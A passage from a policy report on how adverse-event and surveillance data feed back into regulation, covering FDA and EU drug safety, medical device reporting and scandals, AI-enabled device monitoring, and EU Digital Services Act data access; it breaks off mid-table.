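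The researchers' definition of corroboration also lowered the figure. They required a study to find a statistically significant link between drug and event, and excluded case reports. Such a study may be impossible for rare reactions. Suppose a drug doubles the risk of a reaction that normally strikes one person in 100,000 a year. Among 200,000 users, researchers would expect four cases in a year instead of two, but they would see four or more about 14% of the time even if the drug had no effect. A careful case report can be more informative, especially if the reaction stopped when the patient came off the drug and returned when the patient resumed it.

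A low threshold makes sense for an extra line on a label, which is a minor change and easy to reverse, but it is harder to defend for stronger measures. Singh and Loke (2012), in *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials*, cite a review of the FDA's major safety actions in 2009, such as withdrawals and boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US label). About two-thirds of these actions relied on spontaneous case reports. The standard for adding a warning is "reasonable evidence of a causal association", and Singh and Loke point out that "reasonable" is open to interpretation. Without seeing the FDA's reasoning, outsiders can't tell whether it needs better evidence or only needs to publish the evidence it has.

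### The European route

In the European Union, reports go into a shared database called EudraVigilance, which national regulators and the European Medicines Agency search for safety signals. The agency's Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) then assesses the signals. It can recommend a change to the product information, ask for a new study, refer the matter for a wider review or close the case. Other EU or national bodies make the binding decisions, so the assessment is formally separate from the decision.

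*Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update* (Insani, Pacurariu and colleagues, 2018) covers the 300 signals that the committee assessed between September 2012 and May 2016. The study excluded 94 that had gone to other procedures, 20 that had led to other kinds of action and 14 that were unfinished or poorly documented. Of the remaining 172, 101 (59%) led to an update of the product information and 71 to no action beyond routine monitoring. The 59% is not comparable with the FDA's 78%, because Insani and colleagues excluded signals that led to other actions, which Dhodapkar and colleagues included.

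In the European data, an update was more likely if the suspected reaction was serious, if the drug was no more than five years old, or if someone could explain how the drug might cause the harm. For example, the committee rejected a link between two large-molecule drugs and brain tumours partly because the molecules were unlikely to pass from the blood into the brain. The odds of an update were 7.8 times as high when the signal had support from at least three types of source, such as case reports, clinical trials and animal studies. That figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 40.1, because only 20 signals had that much support.

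Disproportionate reporting made no clear difference to whether the committee updated the product information. The committee did so for 56% of the signals with disproportionate reporting and 60% of those without it. The statistic may already have helped to decide which signals reached the committee, but other evidence seems to matter more once a signal is there. European regulators also act on case reports alone, which were the only evidence behind 43% of the updates.

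### Vioxx and the 2007 Act

The American system got many of its present powers after the Vioxx scandal, in which adverse-event reports played little part. Merck began selling Vioxx, a painkiller for arthritis, in 1999. It was meant to cause fewer stomach ulcers and bleeds than older painkillers, and a trial of about 8,000 patients published in November 2000 confirmed that it did. But 0.4% of the patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% on an older drug, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether Vioxx was harmful or naproxen was protective.

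The FDA wanted the heart findings on the label, and Merck disputed the wording. The new label did not appear until April 2002, and it listed the findings under "precautions" rather than in the more prominent "warnings" section. In 2004 a trial that compared Vioxx with a placebo settled the argument. Patients on Vioxx had 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patient-years (equivalent to 100 people followed for a year), compared with 0.78 for those on the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004 without an order from the FDA.

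Adverse-event reports were poorly suited to finding this harm, because many older people with arthritis have heart attacks anyway. Only a comparison between similar groups of people could reveal the extra cases.

Before 2007, the FDA could ask a company to change a drug's label but could not dictate the words. If negotiations failed, its main alternative was to try to take the drug off the market, which was too drastic for a dispute about wording and would have harmed patients who needed the drug. The FDA also could not require new safety studies after approval, except in some cases, such as drugs approved early on provisional evidence. For most drugs, it depended on companies' promises to do the studies. In 2006 it reported that companies had yet to start about two-thirds of the outstanding studies they had promised.

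In November 2004 David Graham, an FDA safety scientist who had studied the records of a large Californian health plan, told a Senate committee that Vioxx had probably caused between 88,000 and 139,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. In 2005 Sandra Kweder, a senior FDA official, told senators that the agency could not dictate the wording of a company's drug label. In 2006 both Congress's auditors and the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the government, recommended giving the FDA stronger powers over drugs already on sale.

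The trials and Graham's estimate made the matter urgent, but they showed only that one drug was dangerous, and it was already off the market. The testimony about labels and unfinished studies gave Congress a reason to change the rules for all the others. It also helped that an analysis in May 2007 linked the diabetes drug Avandia to heart attacks, so Vioxx no longer looked like an isolated case. Congress also had to pass a drug bill by the end of September, because the law that let the FDA charge drug companies the fees that paid for many of its reviewers was about to expire. It is hard to say how long the safety provisions would have taken without that deadline.

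The FDA Amendments Act, which became law on 27 September 2007, lets the FDA start a formal process when it learns of a new serious risk that belongs on a drug's label. The company has 30 days to propose wording or explain why it disagrees, and if talks fail the FDA can order the change. The FDA can also require studies and clinical trials after approval, impose a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS), and fine companies that don't comply. The Act also created the quarterly list of signals and required the FDA to build a system for actively searching health records. Congress did not adopt a proposal to move drug safety into a separate centre, so the FDA still both approves drugs and decides whether those approvals were mistakes.

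This case meets the test for real feedback. Congress based the 2007 Act mainly on the two trials and the evidence that the FDA's powers were weak. The Act came almost seven years after the first trial was published and three years after the withdrawal.

### Searching the records with Sentinel

The health-record system that Congress ordered is called Sentinel. Participating insurers and health organisations convert their records to a common format but keep them on their own computers. When the FDA has a question, the operations centre sends them a program, and each organisation runs it on its own data and returns only summary results. This lets the FDA study millions of patients without collecting their records in one place. According to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025), the network held 1.3 billion person-years of data in April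 2024 and was adding new data on 128.7 million people.

Unlike adverse-event reports, Sentinel counts everyone who took a drug, including the people who came to no harm, and can compare them with similar people who took something else. For example, a registry of pregnant women who took modafinil or armodafinil, two drugs that keep people awake, had suggested a link to heart defects in their babies. The registry was small, and the women may have differed from other mothers in ways that affected the result. Two Sentinel analyses found no association with heart defects, and a third found none with other malformations.

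The FDA advanced 86 studies through its Sentinel system from 2022 to 2024. They contributed to four label changes and one product withdrawal. In 17 studies, the FDA concluded, partly from the results, that it didn't need to act. The longer record is similar, with the Sentinel Initiative (2024) reporting that the FDA used ARIA, the system's core, to evaluate 170 safety concerns from 2016 to 2023. The assessments contributed to label changes for 12 of those concerns, or 7%.

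Twelve label changes in eight years are few warnings, but surveillance can also save patients from losing a useful drug by finding that a suspected risk is absent or that the label already describes it properly. Sentinel has also helped to remove restrictions. Clozapine treats schizophrenia that other treatments haven't helped, but it can destroy white blood cells, so from 2015 patients taking it needed regular blood tests under a REMS. In 2023 the FDA began to re-examine the programme and used Sentinel to study how many patients had the tests and how many developed the blood disorder. Its advisers voted 14 to 1 in November 2024 that documenting the tests was not necessary for safe use. The REMS ended in June 2025, about 21 months after the review began.

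So far Sentinel has been much better at testing suspicions than at finding new ones. Since 2022 the FDA has also searched Sentinel's data without a particular harm in mind, using software that compares many diagnoses at once. The first three searches, including one on the diabetes drug semaglutide, mostly turned up known side effects or conditions patients already had. By the end of 2024 the FDA had investigated two alerts from these searches as possible new signals and closed both after a preliminary check. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real-World Evidence to Inform Decision-Making* (2025) describes a similar pattern elsewhere. In a review of more than 2,400 drug safety signals from 1986 to 2019, only 2.9% were based on epidemiological data, and most of the studies behind them were checking signals that had first appeared in other sources.

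The main limit is that insurance claims are made for billing and leave out much of the clinical detail. From 2022 to 2024 the FDA recorded 134 safety concerns that it judged ARIA insufficient to assess, 125 of them before it had approved the drug. These judgements matter because the law lets the FDA require a company to run a safety study only after finding that adverse-event reports and ARIA are insufficient. The Sentinel Operations Center has been adding electronic health records to fill some of the gaps. Insurance claims can still support a warning when they capture the harm. A study in a separate FDA programme contributed to a 2021 warning that the shingles vaccine Shingrix may cause Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder.

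### Whether the Act made the FDA faster

Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Drug Safety-Related Actions*, tested whether the 2007 Act sped up the FDA's responses. They took all 560 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2019 and followed them to the end of 2024. They recorded the first time the FDA withdrew a drug for safety reasons, added or strengthened a boxed warning, or issued a safety communication. They did not count ordinary label changes. The FDA took at least one of these actions on 130 drugs (23.2%). The researchers compared drugs approved before and after 25 March 2008:

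| | Approved before | Approved after |
|---|---|---|
| New drugs | 164 | 396 |
| Drugs with a first action within five years | 34 (20.7%) | 57 (14.4%) |
| Median time to that action | 3.1 years | 1.8 years |

Among drugs with an action in their first five years, the action came sooner for the newer group, a statistically significant difference. But when Doernberg and colleagues compared all the drugs and adjusted for their characteristics, they found no significant difference in the time to a first action.

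Both results can hold because they cover different sets of drugs. The median covers only the minority of drugs that had an action within five years, while the comparison of all drugs also includes the rest, counted as having had no action by the end of the study. First actions came earlier among the newer drugs, but a smaller share of those drugs had one. The reported quartiles imply that after two years the FDA had acted on about 5% of the older drugs and at least 7% of the newer ones. After five years it had acted on 21% of the older drugs and 14% of the newer ones. Because the older group started behind and then overtook the newer one, a single comparison over the whole period can miss a real change in timing.

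The median can also fall even if the regulator acts no sooner on any drug. If a regulator acts on five drugs after one, two, three, four and five years, the median is three years. If the two slowest cases never arise, perhaps because better trials catch those risks before approval, the median drops to two years. The fall from 3.1 to 1.8 years may therefore reflect a change in which drugs needed action.

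For all drugs, the adjusted time to first action after the Act was an estimated 40% of what it had been before. The confidence interval ran from 15% to 107%, which is compatible with a very large improvement or a slight slowdown, so the result doesn't show that the Act had no effect. The comparison may also understate the effect, because the Act gave the FDA new powers over drugs already on sale. A drug approved in 2006 counts as "before", but it spent most of its first five years under the new law. Since the study left out ordinary label changes, it can't show whether the power to order them ended delays like the one over Vioxx.

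Among drugs approved after October 2013, those for which the FDA had required a study at approval reached their first action in about 35% of the time it took the other drugs. The required studies may have uncovered risks faster, but it is at least as likely that the FDA required studies of drugs it was already worried about.

### Frequent product actions and rare rule changes

Drug surveillance leads almost entirely to actions on individual products. Fan, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, traced 214 drugs for rare diseases that the FDA approved from 1999 to 2018. Safety findings led to 641 label changes across 148 of these drugs (69.2%). Eight drugs received a new boxed warning, one left the market for two months, and the FDA permanently withdrew none for safety reasons. How label changes affect prescribing and the number of adverse events is often unclear,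 according to the Duke-Margolis Center for Health Policy (2019), which worked with the FDA on the question.

The class-wide warning on beta-blockers is harder to classify as a product action or a rule change. It covered many products at once, as a rule does, but the FDA made it under existing powers by changing the labels of drugs already on sale. It placed no new duty on the makers of other drugs. Ending the clozapine programme was also a product action, because it did not change the rules for such programmes.

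The 2007 analysis of the diabetes drug Avandia changed what the FDA expected of later drugs. In December 2008 the FDA told companies developing drugs for type 2 diabetes to show that they didn't unacceptably raise the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Before approval, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio had to be below 1.8, so the data had to rule out an increase of 80% or more. If the upper end was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company generally had to run another trial after approval to rule out an increase of 30% or more. These requirements were formally guidance, but a company that ignored them risked having its drug refused approval.

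The two limits reflect a compromise between safety and speed. If a trial has equal groups, a total of $N$ heart attacks and strokes, and no difference between the groups, the upper end is roughly

$$\exp\left(1.96 \times \frac{2}{\sqrt{N}}\right)$$

If a trial finds the same risk in both groups, the upper bound of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio falls below 1.8 with about 45 events and below 1.3 with about 224. By accepting the 1.8 limit at first, the FDA let patients have a drug after a fifth of the evidence and collected the rest while they were using it.

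Of the trials that followed, those completed by 2020 found no added risk of heart attacks or strokes, and some of the drugs reduced that risk. These results gave the FDA a reason to revisit its requirement, and in March 2020 it withdrew the 2008 guidance and proposed a replacement without the two limits.

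## Medical device reports and their effect on the rules

In the diabetes trials, researchers could count heart attacks because they knew which drug each patient had taken. With medical devices, the FDA often can't tell exactly which product a report concerns. Reports on hip implants, insulin pumps, software that reads scans and other devices all go into one American database, MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). More than two million arrive each year, according to the FDA's *MDR Data Files*.

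### How a report reaches MAUDE

The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* lists who must report what. The deadlines run from the day the reporter learns of the event:

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions | FDA | 30 days |
| Manufacturer | Events that need action to prevent substantial harm to public health, or that the FDA has singled out | FDA | 5 working days |
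| Importer | Deaths and serious injuries | FDA and manufacturer | 30 days |
| Importer | Dangerous malfunctions | Manufacturer | 30 days |
| Hospital or similar facility | Deaths | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital or similar facility | Serious injuries | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |

The duty to report malfunctions covers near misses. When an infusion pump stops and a nurse notices in time, the manufacturer must still report the fault if it would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone if it happened again. However, the hospital doesn't have to tell anyone, so the manufacturer may never find out.

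Many reports arrive late. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* summarises a study of 4.4 million manufacturer reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. Manufacturers filed 71% on time and 13.6% late, and two-thirds of the late reports took more than six months. The other 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. BMJ Group's figure of over 1.2 million reports that missed the deadline includes this last group, an unknown number of which were late. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports, so a regulator could prevent many late reports by pursuing a few companies.

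Many reports also fail to identify the device precisely. A 2013 rule requires manufacturers to give their devices a unique device identifier. One part of this code gives the manufacturer and model, and the other can give the lot number, serial number and expiry date, according to NESTcc's *UDI Center*. The FDA's *Device Adverse Event Overview* warns that some reports have no identifier and that the identifiers in the others are not validated.

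Suppose a factory makes 20 batches of an implant and one batch is brittle. If 40 reports give only the brand, the implant may look slightly worse than its competitors. If the reports also give the lot number, and 38 of the 40 involve the same batch, the fault is obvious and hospitals can look for the patients who have those implants. Identifiers would also help establish how many patients have each model, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. American insurance claims usually show that a patient had a hip replacement but not which model, so Sentinel, which follows drugs through such records, can't easily do the same for implants.

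Device reports lead to action. Almost half of the safety communications that the FDA issued about devices from 2011 to 2019 began with a signal from these reports, according to an analysis described by the trade news site MedTech Dive.

### The reports that the public could not see

For two decades, millions of reports stayed out of MAUDE. In 1997 the FDA began to exempt manufacturers from filing individual reports on certain well-known problems if they sent quarterly summaries instead, a programme called alternative summary reporting. In June 2019 Shuren, the head of the FDA's device centre, said in *Statement on agency’s efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting* that the FDA had granted 108 exemptions and that the summaries had let its staff concentrate on new and poorly understood risks.

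This made some sense, because the FDA learns little from repeated reports of the same fault. But a well-known fault can become more common, and doctors who searched MAUDE had no way to notice. MAUDE showed only 84 reports of harm from surgical staplers in 2016, while the FDA had received nearly 10,000 through the summaries.

Journalists brought the programme to public attention. In November 2018 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) began publishing the Implant Files, which showed that makers of breast implants had reported thousands of apparent injuries in summaries, according to ICIJ's *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports*. In March 2019 Kaiser Health News (now KFF Health News) revealed that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the hidden database since 2016. In June the FDA revoked the exemptions of the last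 13 manufacturers and published the old summaries.

KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA’s Hidden Device Database* counted 5.7 million incidents in the summaries. Blood glucose meters accounted for 2.4 million, dental implants for 2.1 million and breast implants for nearly half a million. The summaries included 176 deaths. The programme did not allow deaths to be reported this way, except for some involving heart valves implanted at least five years earlier, but 59 of the 176 fell outside that exception.

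Brennan (2019) reports in *FDA Releases 20 Years of Data on Medical Device Adverse Event Reports* that the FDA said it hadn't published the summaries sooner because their format didn't suit the public database. The agency had started to wind the programme down in 2017, when it began requiring companies to file a companion report in MAUDE with the number of events in each summary. Even so, KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm* found that the FDA accepted more than 190,000 injury reports through the programme in the first nine months of 2018.

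A narrower programme replaced it. Manufacturers of eligible devices can still report malfunctions in quarterly summaries, which appear in MAUDE, but they must report deaths and serious injuries individually. About 87% of device types were eligible in 2019. One entry can cover many malfunctions, so counting entries without checking the field for the number of events undercounts them.

The stapler reports helped change a rule. American law sorts devices into three classes by risk, and staplers were in Class I, the lowest, so most could go on sale without FDA review. The day after the March 2019 article, the FDA warned hospitals about staplers, and in April it proposed moving those used inside the body to Class II. The evidence was an FDA review that had found more than 32,000 malfunctions, over 9,000 serious injuries and 366 deaths, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA shutters its alternative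 device report database*. The FDA finalized the change in October 2021.

The rule, the data and the responsible body are all on record. The hidden stapler reports went back to 2001, so the feedback lag was about 20 years if they count as the first evidence. The final rule came only two and a half years after the newspaper article. The FDA must have started its review before the article appeared, but the timing suggests that publicity helped turn the evidence into a rule.

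### Metal-on-metal hips and the joint registries

Surgeons usually see a stapler fail, but a hip implant may take years to fail. Some implants of every kind eventually fail, so a single failure is little evidence that a model is defective, just as a single heart attack was little evidence that Vioxx caused heart attacks.

In a metal-on-metal hip implant, both the ball and the socket are metal. As they rub together, they can release cobalt and chromium, which may damage the surrounding muscle and bone. DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson company, launched a metal-on-metal hip called the ASR in 2003 and brought it to the United States in 2005. DePuy didn't have to run a clinical trial first because American law allows many devices to be sold through a route called 510(k) clearance if they are similar enough to one already on the market.

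Australia's national joint registry records each hip replacement, the implant used and any later operation to replace it (a revision), so it has both the number of implants and the number of failures. In 2007 the registry reported that the ASR hip implant needed revision unusually often. By 2010 the registry for England and Wales showed that 12% to 13% of ASR patients needed a revision within five years. The limit in British guidance at the time was 10% within ten years.

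Differences of this size appear quickly in a registry. Among 500 patients, a 5% revision rate would mean 25 revisions and a 12% rate would mean 60. But registry data can't show why the implants fail, and they don't identify patients with tissue damage who haven't had another operation.

*Descriptive analysis of postmarket surveillance data for hip implants* (Pane, Verhamme and colleagues, 2020) credits the Australian registry with identifying the problem and says that the manufacturers had failed to review such data effectively. The study concerns a different kind of hip implant, but it shows how little MAUDE can add. It found 2,377 reports from 2008 to 2017, of which 45% listed the problem as "unknown". Manufacturers had examined the implant in only 18% of cases. The number of reports rose from 84 in 2009 to 452 in 2017, but a failure rate can't be calculated without the number of implants.

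The response to the ASR took several steps:

| Date | Step | Time since the registry's 2007 report |
|---|---|---|
| December 2009 | DePuy withdraws the ASR in Australia | About 2 years |
| August 2010 | DePuy recalls it worldwide, after about 93,000 operations | About 3 years |
| May 2011 | The FDA orders makers of metal-on-metal hips to study their patients | Nearly 4 years |
| January 2013 | The FDA proposes to require full approval for metal-on-metal total hips | Over 5 years |
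| February 2016 | The FDA makes the requirement final | Over 8 years |

The withdrawal and the recall were product actions. The 2011 orders went further by covering all the companies selling such hips and requiring new evidence, including how much metal was getting into patients' blood, but the FDA issued them under an existing power. Only the 2016 order changed the rule for the whole class, so the feedback lag was over eight years for the rule and about three for the recall.

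These hips had always been in Class III, the highest-risk class. Class III devices normally need full approval, which requires the company to show with its own evidence that the device is safe and effective. But when Congress created the system in 1976, it let older types of device use the easier route until the FDA called for full approval. The FDA took 40 years to do so for metal-on-metal total hips, and by then most manufacturers had stopped selling them.

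The weakness in the rule was known before the recall. Congress told the FDA in 1990 to deal with the remaining old device types, and in January 2009 congressional auditors urged the agency to hurry. The registry data were therefore not the only reason for the change, though they probably explain why the FDA finally acted on these hips.

### PIP breast implants and the European regulation

In Europe, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) committed fraud by filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel named in its paperwork. European governments rely on private certifiers, called notified bodies, to check manufacturers, rather than approving most devices themselves. PIP's certifier announced its visits in advance, which gave the company time to hide the evidence.

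Monitoring did help uncover the fraud. French regulators had noticed a rise in reports of ruptured implants, and in March 2010 they inspected the factory, found the unapproved silicone and stopped sales. Several hundred thousand women around the world had the implants. In December 2011 the French government advised women to have them removed, and in December 2013 a court sentenced PIP's founder to four years in prison.

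The European Commission proposed a new device regulation in September 2012. The EU adopted it in April 2017, seven years after the inspection, and it began to apply in May 2021. In 2023 the EU gave manufacturers more time, so some devices certified under the old rules can stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028.

The scandal affected the content of the rules as well as their timing. In 2013, while the larger reform was still being negotiated, the Commission tightened the supervision of certifiers and recommended unannounced visits to factories. The 2017 regulation made those visits compulsory at least once every five years. This rule clearly responds to PIP's deception. With perfect rupture statistics, regulators would have known that the implants were bad, but they could have learned only from an inspection that the company was lying about the silicone.

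The regulation also sets reporting deadlines for manufacturers, which *Global pharmacovigilance reporting* lists as two days for a serious public health threat, 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health, and 15 days for other serious incidents. Manufacturers must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if it could affect the balance of a device's risks and benefits. American device law has no reporting requirement triggered by a pattern of incidents.

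PIP was only part of the reason for the regulation. The Commission had been consulting on a reform since 2008, before the fraud came to light, and the failures of metal-on-metal hips added to the pressure. Monitoring data exposed PIP, but the scandal did more than the data to push the reform through. The feedback passes the test for the rule, the body and the lag. It is weakest on the data, because no particular set of incident reports explains the whole regulation.

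The regulation also provided for a shared European database, EUDAMED, which was due in 2020. Four of its six modules became compulsory in May 2026. They cover companies, devices and their identifiers, certificates, and the work of national inspectors. The module for incident reports was not among them, so sixteen years after the PIP inspection Europe still had no compulsory central database of the harm devices cause.

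### What the reports say about AI-enabled devices

American reports on AI-enabled medical devices are public, but they are few and hard to interpret. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 823 such devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 in MAUDE, the FDA's database of device problems. A system that identifies microbes in laboratory samples accounted for 319 of the reports and a blood glucose monitor for 275, together 63%. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports, but the four largest product groups in their breakdown make up only 82%.

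Without usage figures, this concentration of reports doesn't show that the two products are dangerous, and their manufacturers may simply be more careful about reporting. Many of the reports on the glucose monitor described users' mistakes, such as using an expired test strip.

Important details were missing more often than in reports on devices generally:

| Information missing | AI-enabled devices | All devices |
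|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The place matters a great deal for AI, because software that works well in one hospital may work badly in another with different patients.

MAUDE lists 857 of the 943 reports as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and two as deaths. According to the reports, neither death was related to the device. In one of the injury reports, heart-scan software had appeared to miss a patient's disease, but the manufacturer found that a human analyst had made the mistake. The categories can also understate harm. MedTech Dive describes a review of 1,000 reports on devices of all kinds that seemed to involve a patient's death. Reporters had filed 23% of them under another category or none.

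The main problem, which better filing would not solve, is that AI software can fail without malfunctioning in any single case. Suppose a program gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, and only 30 have it. The program is badly wrong, because about 80 should have had the disease if its estimates were accurate. Yet none of the 70 patients without the disease has grounds for a report, because the program gave each of them a 20% chance of not having it. The error shows up only when someone compares many predictions with outcomes.

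Babic and colleagues describe other failures of this kind. Software may perform worse when doctors use it on patients who differ from those in its training data, or when the link between symptoms and disease changes over time. A skin cancer program might rely on the contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin, and raise too many false alarms for pale patients. Doctors may also find a program useless and ignore it, so nobody has a reason to file a report.

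Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers should tell the FDA every quarter whether they have significantly changed the training data or the conditions of use have changed. Manufacturers would also check whether similar patients get similar results and how well the software works for different groups. These measures would suit the failures better than individual reports do. But Babic and colleagues acknowledge that a manufacturer may not know that a hospital's patients have changed. A manufacturer also can't measure accuracy without learning from hospitals which patients had the disease.

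Recalls are another sign that the reports miss problems. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI-enabled devices until August 2024. Companies had recalled 43, typically about 15 months after FDA authorisation. For 22 of the 43, the researchers found no MAUDE report and no safety notice on the websites of regulators in 18 European countries. The companies may have found these faults themselves before anyone came to harm. The researchers may also have missed some reports, because they had to search by device and manufacturer name.

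Of the devices with a published clinical study, 2.6% were recalled, compared with 7.8% of those known to have no such study. The difference shrank once Ren and colleagues accounted for other characteristics. For a typical radiology device with no safety reports, they estimated a 3.7% chance of a recall within a year with a study and 4.9% without one. The uncertainty ranges overlapped heavily, so their analysis is weak evidence that more testing before release would prevent recalls. The most commonly reported problems with recalled devices concerned how people used them, followed by software faults and unexpected results.

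### Approving updates in advance

When monitoring shows that AI software has become less accurate, the manufacturer may want to retrain it. A significant change to an authorised device normally needs a new application to the FDA, which can delay the repair. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, which lists future changes and the tests each must pass. If an update follows the plan, the manufacturer can release it without applying again.

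FDA guidance, which the agency finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, divides such a plan into three parts. Take an invented program that finds fractures on X-rays:

1. The description of modifications lists the planned changes. Here the company wants to retrain the program on images from new hospitals.
2. The modification protocol explains how the company will make and test each change. The new version must find at least 95% of the fractures in 2,000 images it has not seen before, and it must do no worse than the old version for any age group.
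3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks. For instance, images from new hospitals could make the program more accurate there but less accurate elsewhere.

If the new version finds only 93% of the fractures, the company can't release it under the plan. If the company wants the program to look for tumours as well, it needs a new application, because the plan doesn't cover that use.

The plan makes product actions faster but doesn't change the rules for other devices. It resembles planned adaptive regulation on a small scale, since the company and the FDA agree on the test before they know the result. The plan works only if the test images resemble the patients the program will see, and someone has to keep checking this after release. The 2022 law lets the FDA require a company to give notice if its device doesn't work as intended under the plan, but this is of little use if the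 company isn't measuring how well the device works.

The FDA has been considering how to get such measurements. In January 2025 it published draft guidance that encouraged companies to describe how they would monitor AI-enabled devices after release. In September 2025 it asked the public how to measure the devices' performance in real use, which data to rely on, and what should prompt further investigation or a response. The request created no new duties. The agency later asked for views on regulating devices that use generative AI. Researchers at Stanford University's HAI institute published their recommendations in October 2026.

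The FDA is changing how it publishes device reports. It planned to move MAUDE into its new Adverse Event Monitoring System by the end of May 2026. *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), which the law firm Morgan Lewis wrote for companies, expects the new system to offer older reports, charts and comparisons between products, which would make patterns easier for outsiders to find. Reporting duties stay the same, so there will still be no report when a program gives 100 patients the wrong odds.

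## Online platform data and its effect on the rules

Companies that run social networks, online marketplaces and search engines hold nearly all the data on how people use their services, because every view, click, complaint and deletion passes through their own computers. The maker of a diagnostic program, by contrast, depends on hospitals to learn which patients were really ill. Stein and Dunlop find it ironic that regulators monitor least the companies that collect the most data. Platforms also change constantly. Engineers can alter the ranking of posts overnight, or for only some users, so a careful study of last year's version may no longer apply.

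AI services share both features, which makes platforms the closest precedent for them. Platform law can also apply to AI services directly. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, placed ChatGPT under the strictest part of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms. That part covers services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The Commission enforces it directly and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

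A service's user count can trigger extra duties. Companies must publish the count every six months, and a service the Commission designates as very large has four months to meet those duties. OpenAI had reported 159.1 million EU users of ChatGPT's search function, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). Companies supply the figures themselves, which can lead to disputes. The fashion retailer Zalando argued that only some of its 83 million users saw products from outside sellers, the part of its business that makes it a platform. It couldn't tell which users these were, so in 2025 an EU court let the Commission count them all. Zalando has appealed.

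### Who receives which data

The Act gives outsiders several ways to obtain data from a very large service:

| Channel | Who receives the data | When | What they may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation database | Anyone | Soon after each decision | Download, analyse and publish |
| Risk assessments and audits | The Commission and the national regulator, then the public in edited form | Every year | Regulators can investigate; others can criticise |
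| Information requests | The Commission | By a deadline it sets | Use the answers as evidence in a case |
| Public data under Article 40 | Independent researchers, including those at nonprofits | After applying to the company | Study risks to society |
| Non-public data under Article 40 | Researchers whom a national regulator has vetted | After the regulator sends a request | Study those risks and the company's remedies |

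When a platform removes a post, makes it harder to find or suspends an account, it must give the user a statement of reasons. It also sends a copy, without personal data, to the public database that the Commission opened in September 2023. Each entry records the type of content, the restriction, the rule or law it was based on, and whether software made the decision.

In its yearly risk assessment, a very large service must examine how its design and use could spread illegal content or harm elections, public health, children or fundamental rights. It must also assess these risks before launching a feature that is likely to have a critical effect on them. The company pays an independent auditor to check each year whether it has met its duties. Regulators receive the full documents, but the company can wait until three months after the audit to publish them and may remove confidential parts.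 The first assessments date from August 2023, but the public did not see most of them until November 2024, after the platforms had had 15 months to change.

National regulators and the Commission also publish a joint yearly report on the most common risks. The first appeared in November 2025 and relied on data from the platforms, according to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies "massive risks" on online platforms*. The second followed in July 2026.

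The Commission can request information that a company hasn't volunteered, including internal documents. A company that gives false answers to a formal demand risks a fine of up to 1% of its annual turnover. The Commission can also inspect offices and order a company to explain its algorithms. Most of the answers stay confidential, so outsiders may learn of them only from a short description when the Commission announces a finding.

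Article 40 gives researchers two ways to get platform data. They can apply directly to the company for public data, such as posts and like counts. For anything else, they need a national regulator to make the request for them, as Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) sets out. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, handles many of these applications because several of the largest American platforms have their EU headquarters in Ireland.

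The second route opened only on 29 October 2025, when a delegated act, a detailed regulation that the Commission had adopted that July, came into force. Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether a video app steers teenagers who watch dieting videos towards content about eating disorders:

1. The psychologist consults the company's list of available data and applies through an EU website, explaining the question, the data needed, the funding and the security arrangements.
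2. The regulator in the company's EU home country has 80 working days, or about 16 weeks, to decide whether to send the company a request.
3. The company has 15 days to object. It may do so only if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets, and it must offer an alternative.
4. If the request stands, the psychologist analyses the data, perhaps only inside a secure system, and must publish the results free of charge.

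No regulator has to respond to the results. Vetted access can produce better evidence than the moderation database because it covers what the app recommended as well as what the company removed. But the app may have changed its recommendations by the time the psychologist gets the data. The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

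### What the moderation database contains

The moderation database is the channel that researchers have studied most. In *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci analysed all 353.12 million entries that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in its first 100 days. They then compared the entries with the transparency reports that the same companies had to publish. The two sources often disagreed about how much of the moderation was automatic:

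| Platform | In the database | In the company's own report |
|---|---|---|
| X | No use of automation | Automation in 36.5% of actions on content and 74.3% of actions on accounts |
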